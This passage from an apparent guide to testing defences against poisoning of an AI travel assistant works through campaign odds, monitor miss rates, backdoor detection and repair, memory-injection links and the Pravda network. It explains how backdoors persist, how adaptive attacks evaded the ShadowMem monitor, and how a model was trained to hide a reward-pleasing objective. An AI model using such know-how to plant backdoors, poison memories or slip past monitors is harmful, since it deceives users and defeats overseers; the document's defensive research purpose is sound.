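Even with correct rates, a team can miscalculate a campaign's chance of success if it combines repeated events incorrectly. In this invented example, a backdoor has a 50% chance of surviving training. If it survives, users trigger it 200 times, and each time the agent has a 2% chance of taking the harmful action. A monitor misses 5% of these actions. The campaign succeeds if at least one action gets past the monitor.

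If the misses are independent, each triggered use has a 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 chance of success. Over the whole campaign, the chance is:

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.001)^200] ≈ 9.1%

But the harmful actions may all look alike, so a monitor that misses one would miss the rest. Suppose it has a 5% chance of missing every action in the campaign and a 95% chance of catching every one. The agent has about a 98.2% chance of acting at least once in 200 uses, so the campaign's chance of success becomes:

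0.5 × 0.05 × [1 − (1 − 0.02)^200] ≈ 2.5%

The expected number of successful actions is the same in both cases: 0.5 × 200 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1. When the monitor misses everything or nothing, fewer campaigns succeed, but each one that does has about four successful actions instead of one. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a breach but greatly understates its severity. The chance of at least one success matters more when a single success would be a disaster, such as a stolen password, while the expected number is more useful when each success costs only a small refund.

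Published results show similar clustering. In *MemoryDojo*, optimised poison affected nearly the same share of later tasks with two memory systems, 46.3% with Letta and 44.0% with A-MEM. The affected tasks were concentrated in fewer runs with Letta, where 50.5% of runs had at least one, compared with 71.0% with A-MEM. Hu and colleagues' planted trigger succeeded in 1.8% of attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once on about 44% of prompts.

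Clustering can also make the separate tests look too reassuring. If an agent takes the harmful action mostly in long, unusual conversations, and the monitor is weakest there, the monitor could miss a far higher share of harmful actions than the 5% measured in short conversations. The team has to test the monitor on the backdoored agent's own actions, in the situations where they occurred.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

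The rates are estimates, and some come from very few cases. Suppose the backdoor survived in two of four training runs, the agent acted in 20 of 1,000 triggered uses, and the monitor missed 5 of 100 harmful actions. These results give the same 50%, 2% and 5%, but the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

A computer can account for this uncertainty by drawing a plausible value for each rate, calculating the campaign's chance of success, and repeating this thousands of times. For a stage with *s* successes in *n* independent tests, researchers often draw the rate from a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s* + 1. This assumes that every rate was equally likely before testing.

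If misses are independent, the average chance of success in the example is about 11%, and the middle 95% of results run from about 2% to 25%. Reporting only 9.1% would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

The same calculation shows which test to run next. Knowing the monitor's miss rate exactly would narrow the range to about 3–18%, and knowing the survival rate exactly would narrow it to about 4–20%. Testing the monitor on a few thousand more actions would therefore help about as much as training many more models, and would cost far less.

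Drawing the rates at random doesn't show whether the misses are independent, so the team should run the calculation once assuming they are and once assuming they aren't, and report both results. It also has to count only independent tests, because 100 harmful actions from one model repeating the same command may amount to a single test of the monitor.

### When to run the whole campaign

A full run is worth doing when the separate tests don't settle a decision. Suppose the travel company will accept a 5% chance that the attack succeeds. In the worked example, the chance is 2.5% if the monitor's misses are all-or-nothing and 9.1% if they are independent, so the company needs to know how the misses cluster. To find out without repeating the training, the team can take a model in which the backdoor survived and simulate 100 deployments, varying the attack and the monitor's settings. The attack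 would succeed in about 18 deployments if misses are independent and about five if they are all-or-nothing.

Full runs also matter when a small change in one stage could have a large effect on the next. On τ-Bench, a filter that removed 20 of 100 poisoned examples could have turned an attack that nearly always worked into one that almost never did, and an average survival rate would not show this. Full runs matter for retraining loops too, because each round changes the data for the next.

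The compute needed depends mainly on which stages of training the campaign includes. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned each τ-Bench agent for five to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 40 to 48 GPU-hours, and used 120 to 160 GPU-hours for each WebArena agent. At that scale, a team could repeat a loop of collection, fine-tuning and deployment with many seeds. A campaign that starts with pretraining needs far more compute, but the team can spread it over many simulated deployments of each trained model.

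Separate tests are still better for studying very rare successes. If one campaign in 1,000 succeeds, a team would need about 3,000 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Starting each stage from saved cases that passed the previous stage lets the team study these successes with far less computation.

If the full campaign succeeds much more or less often than the team calculated from the separate rates, some stages depend on each other in a way the calculation left out. To find where, the team replaces the saved outputs with clean ones, one handover at a time. For example, if the assistant stops saving notes about tea when the team swaps the Eastmere model for its clean twin, the training poison was helping the page that the prankster published months later to influence the assistant.

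## Testing defences in the simulated environment

Once the Eastmere campaign runs from start to finish, the team can add defences. A defence can act on the data before training, on the training itself, on the finished model, or on what the deployed assistant reads, saves and does. The team then has to test whether each defence stops the tea recommendations and whether the assistant can still do its ordinary work.

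### The order of the tests

The team first runs the campaign with no defence. If the assistant recommends the tea in only 2 of 100 simulated deployments, no defence can show much improvement, and the team needs a stronger attack or more deployments. The team then replays the same saved campaigns with each defence on its own, and then with the defences combined. Reusing the campaigns removes much of the chance variation, because the team can count the deployments in which a defence changed the outcome.

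The defence being tested determines how far back a replay has to start. To test a rule about which notes the assistant may save, the team can restart from the saved state in month 8. To test a filter on training data, the team has to retrain the model, because the filter changes what the model learns. One filter and two deployment rules give eight combinations, including no defence, but testing them all takes only two sets of trained models, one trained with the filter and one without.

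Two defences used together can stop more or fewer attacks than their separate results suggest. Suppose the attack succeeds in 60 of 100 deployments without a defence, in 30 with the filter and in 40 with the memory rule. If the two defences work independently, about 20 successes should remain with both (60 × 1/2 × 2/3). If 30 remain, the memory rule stopped only attacks that the filter would have stopped anyway. The number could rise above 30 if, for example, a model that has never read about Eastmere searches the web more often and finds the prankster's other page.

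Comparing a filter with two artificial defences makes its results easier to interpret. A perfect filter uses the inventory to remove every poisoned page, which gives the best result any filter could achieve. A random filter removes as many pages as the filter being tested, but picks them at random, which shows how much of the tested filter's effect comes from having less data.

### Limits on false alarms

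A defence can stop every attack by blocking everything. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents. In one test, an untrained version of the monitor let no attacks through, but it also prevented the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

The team should set limits on false alarms before it runs any attacks. For example, it might allow a filter to discard 1% of clean pages and a monitor to interrupt 2% of ordinary tasks. It then adjusts each defence on clean material until the defence meets its limit, and keeps those settings when measuring how much poison the defence catches. The defences also need a combined limit, because three monitors that each interrupt a different 2% of tasks would together interrupt 6%.

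A sensible limit depends on how rare poison is. Suppose a company scans 1,000 downloaded models, of which 10 are poisoned. Its scanner detects 90% of poisoned models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 poisoned models | 9 | 1 |
| 990 clean models | about 50 | about 940 |

If about 1% of models are poisoned, and a scanner flags 90% of the poisoned models and 5% of the clean ones, only about 15% of the flagged models are poisoned. On a test set of 500 poisoned and 500 clean models, the same scanner would flag 450 poisoned models and 25 clean ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct. Research tests often use balanced sets like this, so a buyer has to redo the calculation with the share of poisoned models it expects to encounter.

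The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% for most of the flagged models to be poisoned. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is below 1%, a team must run it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Alternatively, the company could check the 59 flagged models with a second scanner. If the second scanner has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag about eight of the poisoned models and two or three of the clean ones. But both scanners may flag the same clean model because of the same harmless quirk. Reese and colleagues report that natural trojans in clean models often caused false alarms in the TrojAI programme.

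Many papers report AUROC instead of the detection rate at a fixed limit on false alarms. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A defence can have a respectable AUROC and still have a poor detection rate. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a defence with an AUROC of 0.80 catches about 32% of poisoned cases when the limit on false alarms is 5%, and only 13% when it is 1%.

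### Unfamiliar poison and attackers who adapt

Defenders can prepare for the types of poison they know, but a real attacker may use a different type. The team should therefore withhold whole types of poison from the people who build the defence. For example, the builders might develop a detector using backdoors that change a recommendation, and the team could then test it on backdoors that leak data. Withholding only some examples of a familiar type is easier to arrange, but it mostly measures whether the detector recognises new examples of that type.

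The team should also vary how it trains the test models. Reese and colleagues report that many TrojAI detectors still worked when the architecture or dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to changes in training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

An attacker may learn about the defence and change the attack to avoid it. The red team can test this by repeating its attack with more knowledge each time. It starts with no knowledge of the defence, then learns its design, then which attempts it blocks, and finally the reasons it gives for blocking them. The number of attempts should stay the same throughout, so that any rise in success comes from the extra knowledge. The defenders don't change their settings during these tests. If they improve the defence afterwards, they need to test it on new campaigns, because they have already seen the old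 ones.

### Source checks and data filters

A source check examines where a document came from and whether it has changed, for example by comparing hashes, while a content filter analyses the text itself. A team can test source checks by replaying the split-view and frontrunning attacks with and without them. Content filters are harder to evaluate because they have to separate poison from legitimate text that resembles it.

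There is little evidence that filters can reliably remove poisoned data. None of the pipelines that Zhang and colleagues tested removed text because it was false. Filters designed to find poison, which often look for examples that stand out, also have weaknesses. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on preference training in which 0.5% poisoned data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detection failed to prevent it. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests on web agents, even the best of four filters missed almost a third of the poison.

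Each Eastmere page would look normal on its own, as a plain piece of travel writing with an opinion about tea. The pages look odd only as a group, since no other pages mention the town and these all praise the same brand. A filter that compares pages across sites might detect this. To test it fairly, the team should include clean groups with a similar pattern, such as the enthusiastic reviews that follow a real product launch. If the filter removes those too, it is detecting publicity in general rather than poisoning specifically.

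The share of poison that a filter removes is also a poor measure of how well it protects a model, because a few hundred missed documents can be enough to create a backdoor. To measure that protection, the team has to train a model on what the filter missed.

### Defences during training

With a training-time defence, the developer accepts that some poison will get through and tries to stop the model from learning the attacker's behaviour. Ordinary safety training is an unreliable way to do this. In adversarial training, for example, developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Reese and colleagues point out that in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, this sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

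A more targeted approach is to look for something inside the model that many backdoors share. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues did this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the same prompts containing the trigger to a clean model and a backdoored copy, then ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the two. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors.

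The researchers then tested the features on four backdoors they had not used to find those features. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misclassify sentiment, and by 79% for one that made it give unsafe advice about particular countries. Strengthening another feature made the model misclassify sentiment on 89% of prompts without a trigger. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour.

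To turn this into a defence, Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the shared features while fine-tuning models on poisoned data, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Backdoor | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Features blocked | Used to find the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 95.0% | 3.0% | Yes |
| Prints a threatening message | Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 0.0% | Yes |
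| Gives unsafe advice about a country | Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 2.0% | No |
| Misclassifies sentiment | Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 8.6% | No |
| Gives unsafe advice about a country | Gemma-3-4B | 32.3% | 29.2% | No |

The rows marked "No" are the fairer test, because a defender won't know the attacker's backdoor in advance. Two of those three results are impressive, but the method barely worked on the smaller Gemma model. The method also worked less well against backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, probably because refusal is part of a model's normal safety behaviour.

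A developer using the method needs a sparse autoencoder for its model and a clean copy of that model for comparison. If the poison arrives in fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the clean copy. The travel company has no such copy, because the Eastmere pages were in its pretraining data from the beginning. Mahmoud and colleagues inserted every backdoor through fine-tuning or direct edits to the weights, so their experiments don't show whether blocking the same features would work during pretraining. The experiments also don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who trains a backdoor to avoid the blocked features.

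### Blind tests of finished models

In a blind test, the people scoring the results know which models are poisoned and what the triggers are, but the defenders don't. This prevents defenders from tuning a detector to the test models, unless they can keep resubmitting it and learning from the scores. To reduce that risk, the team can limit submissions and hold some models back for a final test.

TrojAI ran its blind tests in rounds. In each round, research teams developed their detectors on a public set of labelled models, and NIST then tested the detectors on hidden models. Before the real test, teams could check for software faults on a separate server that held a few of the public models. NIST also ran the submitted detectors on the public models. A detector that did much better on these than on the hidden ones had probably learned the peculiarities of the public set, a problem that Reese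 and colleagues describe as constant.

The programme settled on two main ways of finding a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the researchers had similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor became too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably the more successful method in the competition, especially on larger models. But today's largest language models have too many possible inputs for this search to be practical.

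Combining detectors from several research teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, presumably because detectors built in different ways make different mistakes. But the benefit varied when NIST tested the combinations on models it had held back.

A detector may also get a perfect score in a blind test because the test was too easy. In a 2024 round on language models, NIST included poisoned models only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Detectors from four research teams reached an AUROC of 1.0. The testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models, some with weaker backdoors, and the results varied widely, with the worst roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker may be content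 with a weak backdoor if thousands of people use the model. Hu and colleagues' planted trigger worked in only 1.8% of attempts on their largest model, so a test limited to strong backdoors would have excluded it.

Mahmoud and colleagues used the shared features they studied to build another kind of detector, which flags triggered prompts instead of poisoned models. They trained it on a single backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, which is a good example of withholding poison types. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best single feature for each model scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender would need labelled examples of the unknown backdoor to identify it. At these levels, the detector would either miss most triggered prompts or raise many false alarms. It also can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

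A simple control can show whether such a detector has found the backdoor or only the trigger's words. Reese and colleagues tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could pick out triggered prompts even at the input, before the model had processed anything. When the researchers also added the trigger's last word to the clean prompts, the probes at the input did no better than guessing. Probes deeper in the model still worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.935 at the best layer, so the deeper probes had picked up more than the final word.

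### The auditing game

Blind tests can evaluate human auditors as well as automated defences. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not readily admit. The model tried to give answers that reward models would score highly, even where known flaws in reward models made those answers worse for the user. Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data identified it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. One team is too few to prove that access made the difference, but the result suggests that a company renting a model would find a hidden objective harder to detect than its developer would.

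A hidden objective differs from a poisoning campaign. Marks and colleagues controlled the model's training and didn't have to get any text past a crawler or a filter. Their objective also influenced the model's answers on many subjects, so auditors could find signs of it in ordinary conversation, whereas the Eastmere model behaves normally until someone mentions one small town.

The format is still worth copying. The travel company's team could give auditors a model, a searchable copy of its training data and a fixed number of days, and ask what, if anything, is wrong with the model. Some auditors should receive the clean twin, because otherwise an auditor who always reported a backdoor would always be right about whether one existed. The team should also score whether auditors find the right cause, since an auditor could notice the tea recommendations but blame a harmless page.

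### Limits and monitors on a deployed agent

The simplest defences at deployment limit what an agent can do. The travel company could restrict searches to approved sites, stop the assistant from saving notes while it reads a web page, or ask customers to confirm every purchase. These rules don't depend on recognising an attack, and if ordinary software enforces them, an attacker can't bypass them by persuading the assistant to ignore them. They also make the assistant less useful for ordinary tasks, and the team can measure this loss by running all the clean tasks with each rule in place.

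Monitors are more flexible because they judge each case, but they can miss an attack made up of steps that look harmless on their own, such as finding a file, looking up a contact and sending an email. Wang and colleagues designed ShadowMem to defend against such attacks. A small language model keeps a running record of anything relevant to security, separate from the agent's own memory. Before each of the agent's actions, the model updates this record, then approves or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, it reports the reasons to a person.

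The researchers tested ShadowMem against users who led an agent step by step towards a harmful action, and against outsiders who hid instructions in what the agent read over several steps. They compared it with a judge that had the same training but no separate record:

| Attack | Measure | No defence | Judge alone | ShadowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the user | Attack success | 100.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
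| By the user | Ordinary tasks completed | 100.0% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Hidden instructions | Attack success | 98.2% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Hidden instructions | Ordinary tasks completed | 62.2% | 51.4% | 59.5% |

The agent ran on GPT-5.1 in the tests of user attacks and on GPT-4o mini in the tests of hidden instructions. In both settings the record improved security and let the agent finish more of its ordinary work, probably by reminding the judge what the user had asked for.

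Results for MELON, a rival defence, show why a team should test with the model it plans to deploy. MELON cut the success rate of the same long attack with hidden instructions to zero when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, but only to 78.6% when it ran on Llama 3.3. A detector that searches for injected instructions made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o mini, the share completed fell from 62.2% to 24.3%.

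Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. When a hostile user knew ShadowMem's design and targeted both the record and the judge, attack success rose from 8.3% to 12.5%. It reached 16.7% when a strong AI agent rewrote the attack after reading the judge's reasons, and 25.0% when that agent could also read the record. The successful attacks relied on innocent explanations that nothing in the conversation could confirm or contradict. Attacks through hidden instructions never succeeded in these tests, because the monitor could still compare each action with the user's genuine request.

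The figures for user attacks are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the test had only 24 attacks. If so, 8.3% means two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%. The tests of hidden instructions were larger, but ShadowMem had trained on other cases of the same five kinds of attack. These tests therefore show that it can recognise new examples of familiar attacks, but not how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind.

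ShadowMem would not protect the Eastmere assistant in its present form. Its stated scope excludes memory poisoning and harms that don't involve a tool. The monitor's record also starts empty with each task, so when the assistant reads its false note about tea a week later, the record no longer includes the page the note came from. A team could try keeping the record between sessions, but it would then have to test whether an attacker could poison the record too.

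Defences against memory poisoning are an emerging area with little dedicated work, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a July 2026 study of such attacks. The study mentions one system for controlling what agents remember, but its designers built it only to make memory more useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that general defences against prompt injection also leave gaps.

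*MemPoison* compares defences at different points in the memory process and finds that none gives complete protection. Checks made when entries are saved mainly catch those that are harmful on their own. Checks at retrieval help with some entries that become harmful only in combination. Cleaning the retrieved text, or having another model judge it, reduces the overall harm but does not eliminate it, especially when the harm comes from combinations or from entries that stay inactive until triggered. A team that tested only with openly harmful entries could therefore choose a check at saving and wrongly conclude that it was enough.

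The travel company could reasonably start by combining a rule against saving notes from web pages with a check on what the assistant retrieves. The team should test each defence on the same set of notes: some that openly promote the tea, some that promote it only when read together, and some harmless notes about real customers' tastes. It should also record where each defence stopped the attack. A monitor that blocks the recommendation at the last moment protects that customer, but the note stays in memory, so the monitor has to block the recommendation again next time. The monitor's misses may also cluster, as in the earlier calculation of the whole campaign's chance of success.

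### Software for running the tests

Dioptra, an open-source platform from NIST, is one of two publicly funded testbeds that can do part of this work. It runs experiments on machine-learning models and records the settings and data behind each result, so a team can repeat a run later. Users add attacks, defences and metrics as plug-ins, and NIST's examples have included backdoor attacks on image classifiers. NIST publicised a new release in July 2024 and continued to work on the software into 2025. A team that wants to rely on it should first check for a recent release.

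Armory came out of a research programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran on deceptive attacks. It tests attacks and defences mainly on models for images, video and audio, and uses containers so that others can reproduce the results. Its poisoning tests for image classifiers include perfect and random filters for comparison. The programme has ended, so a team that adopts Armory should expect to maintain the code itself.

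Neither Dioptra nor Armory was built to simulate a months-long campaign in an environment with its own copy of the web and an agent that remembers things between sessions. Dioptra is the more natural choice for tracking a large set of experiments, because a team can write plug-ins for the missing parts. Armory is more useful as a source of worked examples. A team that only wants to test an agent's memory can start from *MemoryDojo* and would gain little from the other two tools.

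### Testing recovery

A recovery test starts after the attack has worked. The team gives the defenders the logs they would have in practice and one symptom, such as a complaint from a customer who asked for train times and got advice about tea. The inventory lists the 36 pages in the training data, the page with the hidden instruction and every false note, so the team can score each step of the clean-up.

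The defenders first have to trace the source. They can search the training text for the brand and look up which page the assistant read before it saved the note. The team records how many of the planted items the defenders find, how many harmless ones they wrongly blame, and how long they take. Finding a suspicious item does not prove it caused the problem. If the defenders delete the note and switch off web search, and the assistant still recommends the tea, the cause is probably in the model's weights. To confirm which training pages put it there, they would have to train another model without those pages, perhaps a small one to save money.

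Rolling back means returning to a saved version from before the attack. The model can return to the release before month 6 if the company kept it and can do without the improvements made since. For the assistant's memory, restoring the notes from month 7 would also delete everything customers have told it since then. Removing only the false notes is less disruptive, but it requires a log of where each note came from and a way to find later notes based on the false ones. Agents in *MemoryDojo* often wrote such notes. The team should run the simulation for several more weeks after the clean-up to see whether the tea returns.

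If the company wants to keep the poisoned model, it can try to train the backdoor out. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report that testing the known trigger is not enough to confirm that the backdoor is gone. They put backdoors into small image classifiers and applied published repair methods. Two of these methods cut the original trigger's success rate to 7–21%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The researchers then searched for other small changes to an image that pushed the model's internal activity in the same direction as the original trigger. These alternative triggers worked 63–87% of the time on the repaired models.

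Training the model against an alternative trigger left three of the four kinds of backdoor on the ten-class dataset still responding to such triggers more than 95% of the time. Abad and colleagues conclude that a repair should target the region of the model's internal activity that the triggers lead to, because many different inputs can reach it.

Some of the alternative triggers may not depend on the backdoor, because small, carefully calculated changes can also fool image classifiers that don't have one. The main experiments don't report how often the same search succeeds on a model that was never poisoned. A team that copies the method should also run the search on an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, to measure how much of the 63–87% is due to the backdoor. The attack is also less practical than the original trigger, because the attacker needs access to the model's internals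 and has to calculate a new change for each image. Language models may not have the same problem, but a tester can check by trying paraphrases, related subjects and newly searched triggers after any repair.

A repaired model also has to remain useful. In its later rounds, TrojAI scored repairs with a measure that balanced the fall in attack success against the loss of ordinary accuracy. Reese and colleagues report that two methods did well on this measure. One of them makes a model temporarily forget its task and then relearn it from clean data.

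Retraining on clean data is the most reliable remedy but also the most expensive. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any poison would save the company little money in the Eastmere case. With 36 poisoned pages at random positions, the first one appears, on average, less than 3% of the way through pretraining. If the poison had been in the fine-tuning data instead, the company could go back to the base model and repeat only the cheaper stages that follow pretraining.

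Retraining also fails if the defenders have missed some of the poison. If they found 30 of the 36 pages, the new model will still be trained on the other six. The team should compare this model with one trained after all 36 were removed, using the same questions and number of attempts. Before retraining begins, the defenders also have to remove the instruction page and the false notes from the deployed system, and keep any conversations these influenced out of the new training data. The team can check whether the defenders succeeded by running the simulation through one more release.

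## Checking the simulation against real incidents and larger systems

Suppose the defences cut the number of simulated deployments with a tea recommendation from 60 in 100 to 2 in 100. The travel company can rely on that result only if a real attacker would behave roughly like the prankster, the simulated assistant works like the live one, and the effect is similar in a larger model. A simulation can get one of these right and another wrong, so the team should check each one separately.

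### The Pravda network

The team can compare the prankster with a real attacker, the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and found that a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

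Researchers have observed what the network publishes but have only inferred why. Because the sites had few readers and were awkward to use, the American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for the programs that collect text for chatbots, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in their article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Low readership would also fit a contractor paid by volume.

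The evidence of intent is clearer for a different operator. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, describe 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions. A plan for Germany mentions 200,000 web pages and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month on edited articles. Most of the files don't carry the agency's logo, but RBC-Ukraine's *РФ хоче запустити мережу фейкових "Вікіпедій”, маючи дві мети* notes that Bloomberg confirmed that 42 websites in the screenshots exist, nearly all at one Russian internet address. The files show that someone planned to influence chatbots, but not that Pravda's operators had the same plan or that anyone succeeded.

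### What the chatbot audits found

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it, and the rest did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it also advised caution. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's false stories.

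Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from ten narrowly worded prompts, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's. The other three prompts, about claims that the press had widely debunked, produced none. The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones.

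Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. But an attacker who deliberately filled data voids would produce the same narrow pattern of citations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Alyukov and colleagues think Pravda is unlikely to be doing so, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. Their results are good evidence against a broad influence on chatbots, but much weaker evidence against influence on obscure subjects, where an attacker has little competition.

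Results in later tests also varied with the questions. In July 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that six chatbots debunked recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, a useful control because people would otherwise have used one. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on claims about subjects that the mainstream press had barely covered. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of answers.

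| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 Pravda claims, each with a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow prompts and three on widely debunked claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 15 recent claims, each with a neutral and a leading question | 180 | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim clearly |
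| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a warning |

None of these audits shows that the network changed a model's weights. Most of the chatbots could search the web, so they could have found the claims while answering. An auditor can test for an effect on the weights by switching search off and asking about claims that appeared before the model's training ended. Later claims more likely reached the model through search.

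The audits also can't show that a chatbot would have answered correctly without the Pravda sites, because the same claims appear in the state media those sites copy. GDI ran a small test of this by excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites turned up for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion list and for only one with it. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

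Estimating how many people are affected requires another step of inference. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda* estimates that there are 504,060 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. The organisation calculated this total by multiplying survey and search data by a rate of about 18%, not by counting answers. The rate came from questions that researchers had chosen. If the rate for ordinary users' questions were 1%, the total would be about 28,000.

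### Hidden requests in "Summarize with AI" buttons

Microsoft (2026) documented attempts to poison AI assistants' memories for advertising. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 real businesses, in fields such as health and finance. The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which free software made easy to add. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled message that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

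Microsoft provides much less evidence of effects. Its researchers demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories. But they don't give a success rate for the 50 real prompts or say how many people clicked. They also report that results varied between assistants and over time. Their examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical.

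The report gives no success rate, but it does show a gap in the Eastmere campaign. The prankster's instruction is on a web page, which the assistant can treat as untrusted, whereas the companies' instructions arrive in what looks like the user's own message. A defence that checks only web pages and tool results would miss the companies' instructions. The team should add a version of the campaign in which the customer clicks such a link.

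### Which inputs real cases can set

The two cases can replace some of the team's guesses about the attacker:

| Input | Pravda network | Promotional links |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 3.6 million articles in 2024 | 50 different prompts, with no count of clicks |
| Wording | News stories copied from pro-Kremlin sources | A request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company |
| Route | Public websites designed to rank well in searches | A link that fills in the user's message |
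| Still unknown | How many articles repeat each claim, and how many reach a training set | How often users click, and how often assistants save the note and act on it |

Even the known figures need careful interpretation. The network's 3.6 million articles include copies and translations, so they contain far fewer distinct texts, and removing duplicates could eliminate many of the articles. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which counted more than 800,000 articles on the German site in three years. That is about 730 a day, but in June 2026 the average was only 100 a day. Because output varies this much, a simulation that spread the total evenly would give defenders the wrong picture of a live campaign.

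Microsoft's sample may favour clumsy attacks. The search it recommends to security teams looks for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so it would miss a link containing a subtler wording of the same request. The team can start with the real wording but should also try wording that this search wouldn't catch.

The team should try a range of values for the unknown inputs. If the conclusion changes within a plausible range, the real case isn't enough to settle the question.

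### Replaying a past incident

In a replay, the team feeds the inputs of a past incident through its simulation and compares the outcome with the record. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues is a good candidate because they published their materials. The team would build a search index from the Pravda pages and honest coverage that existed in April 2025, then run the 13 prompts 32 times each, as the researchers did. If the simulation is accurate, about 5% of answers should support a false claim. If the 416 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 3.3% to 7.6%, but the true interval is wider because the answers come from only 13 prompts.

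A simulation can also reach the 5% total without reproducing how the rate varies by prompt, so the team should check both. Pravda sites should appear in about 11% of answers to the narrow prompts and in almost no answers to the other prompts.

The team won't know some settings, such as how highly each chatbot's search engine ranked the Pravda sites. It can adjust these until the replay matches the record, which is called calibration. With enough adjustable settings, almost any simulation can match one audit, so the team has to test the calibrated version on data it didn't use for calibration, such as a set of questions from another audit. Microsoft's report can't be used for calibration or testing because it contains no success rate.

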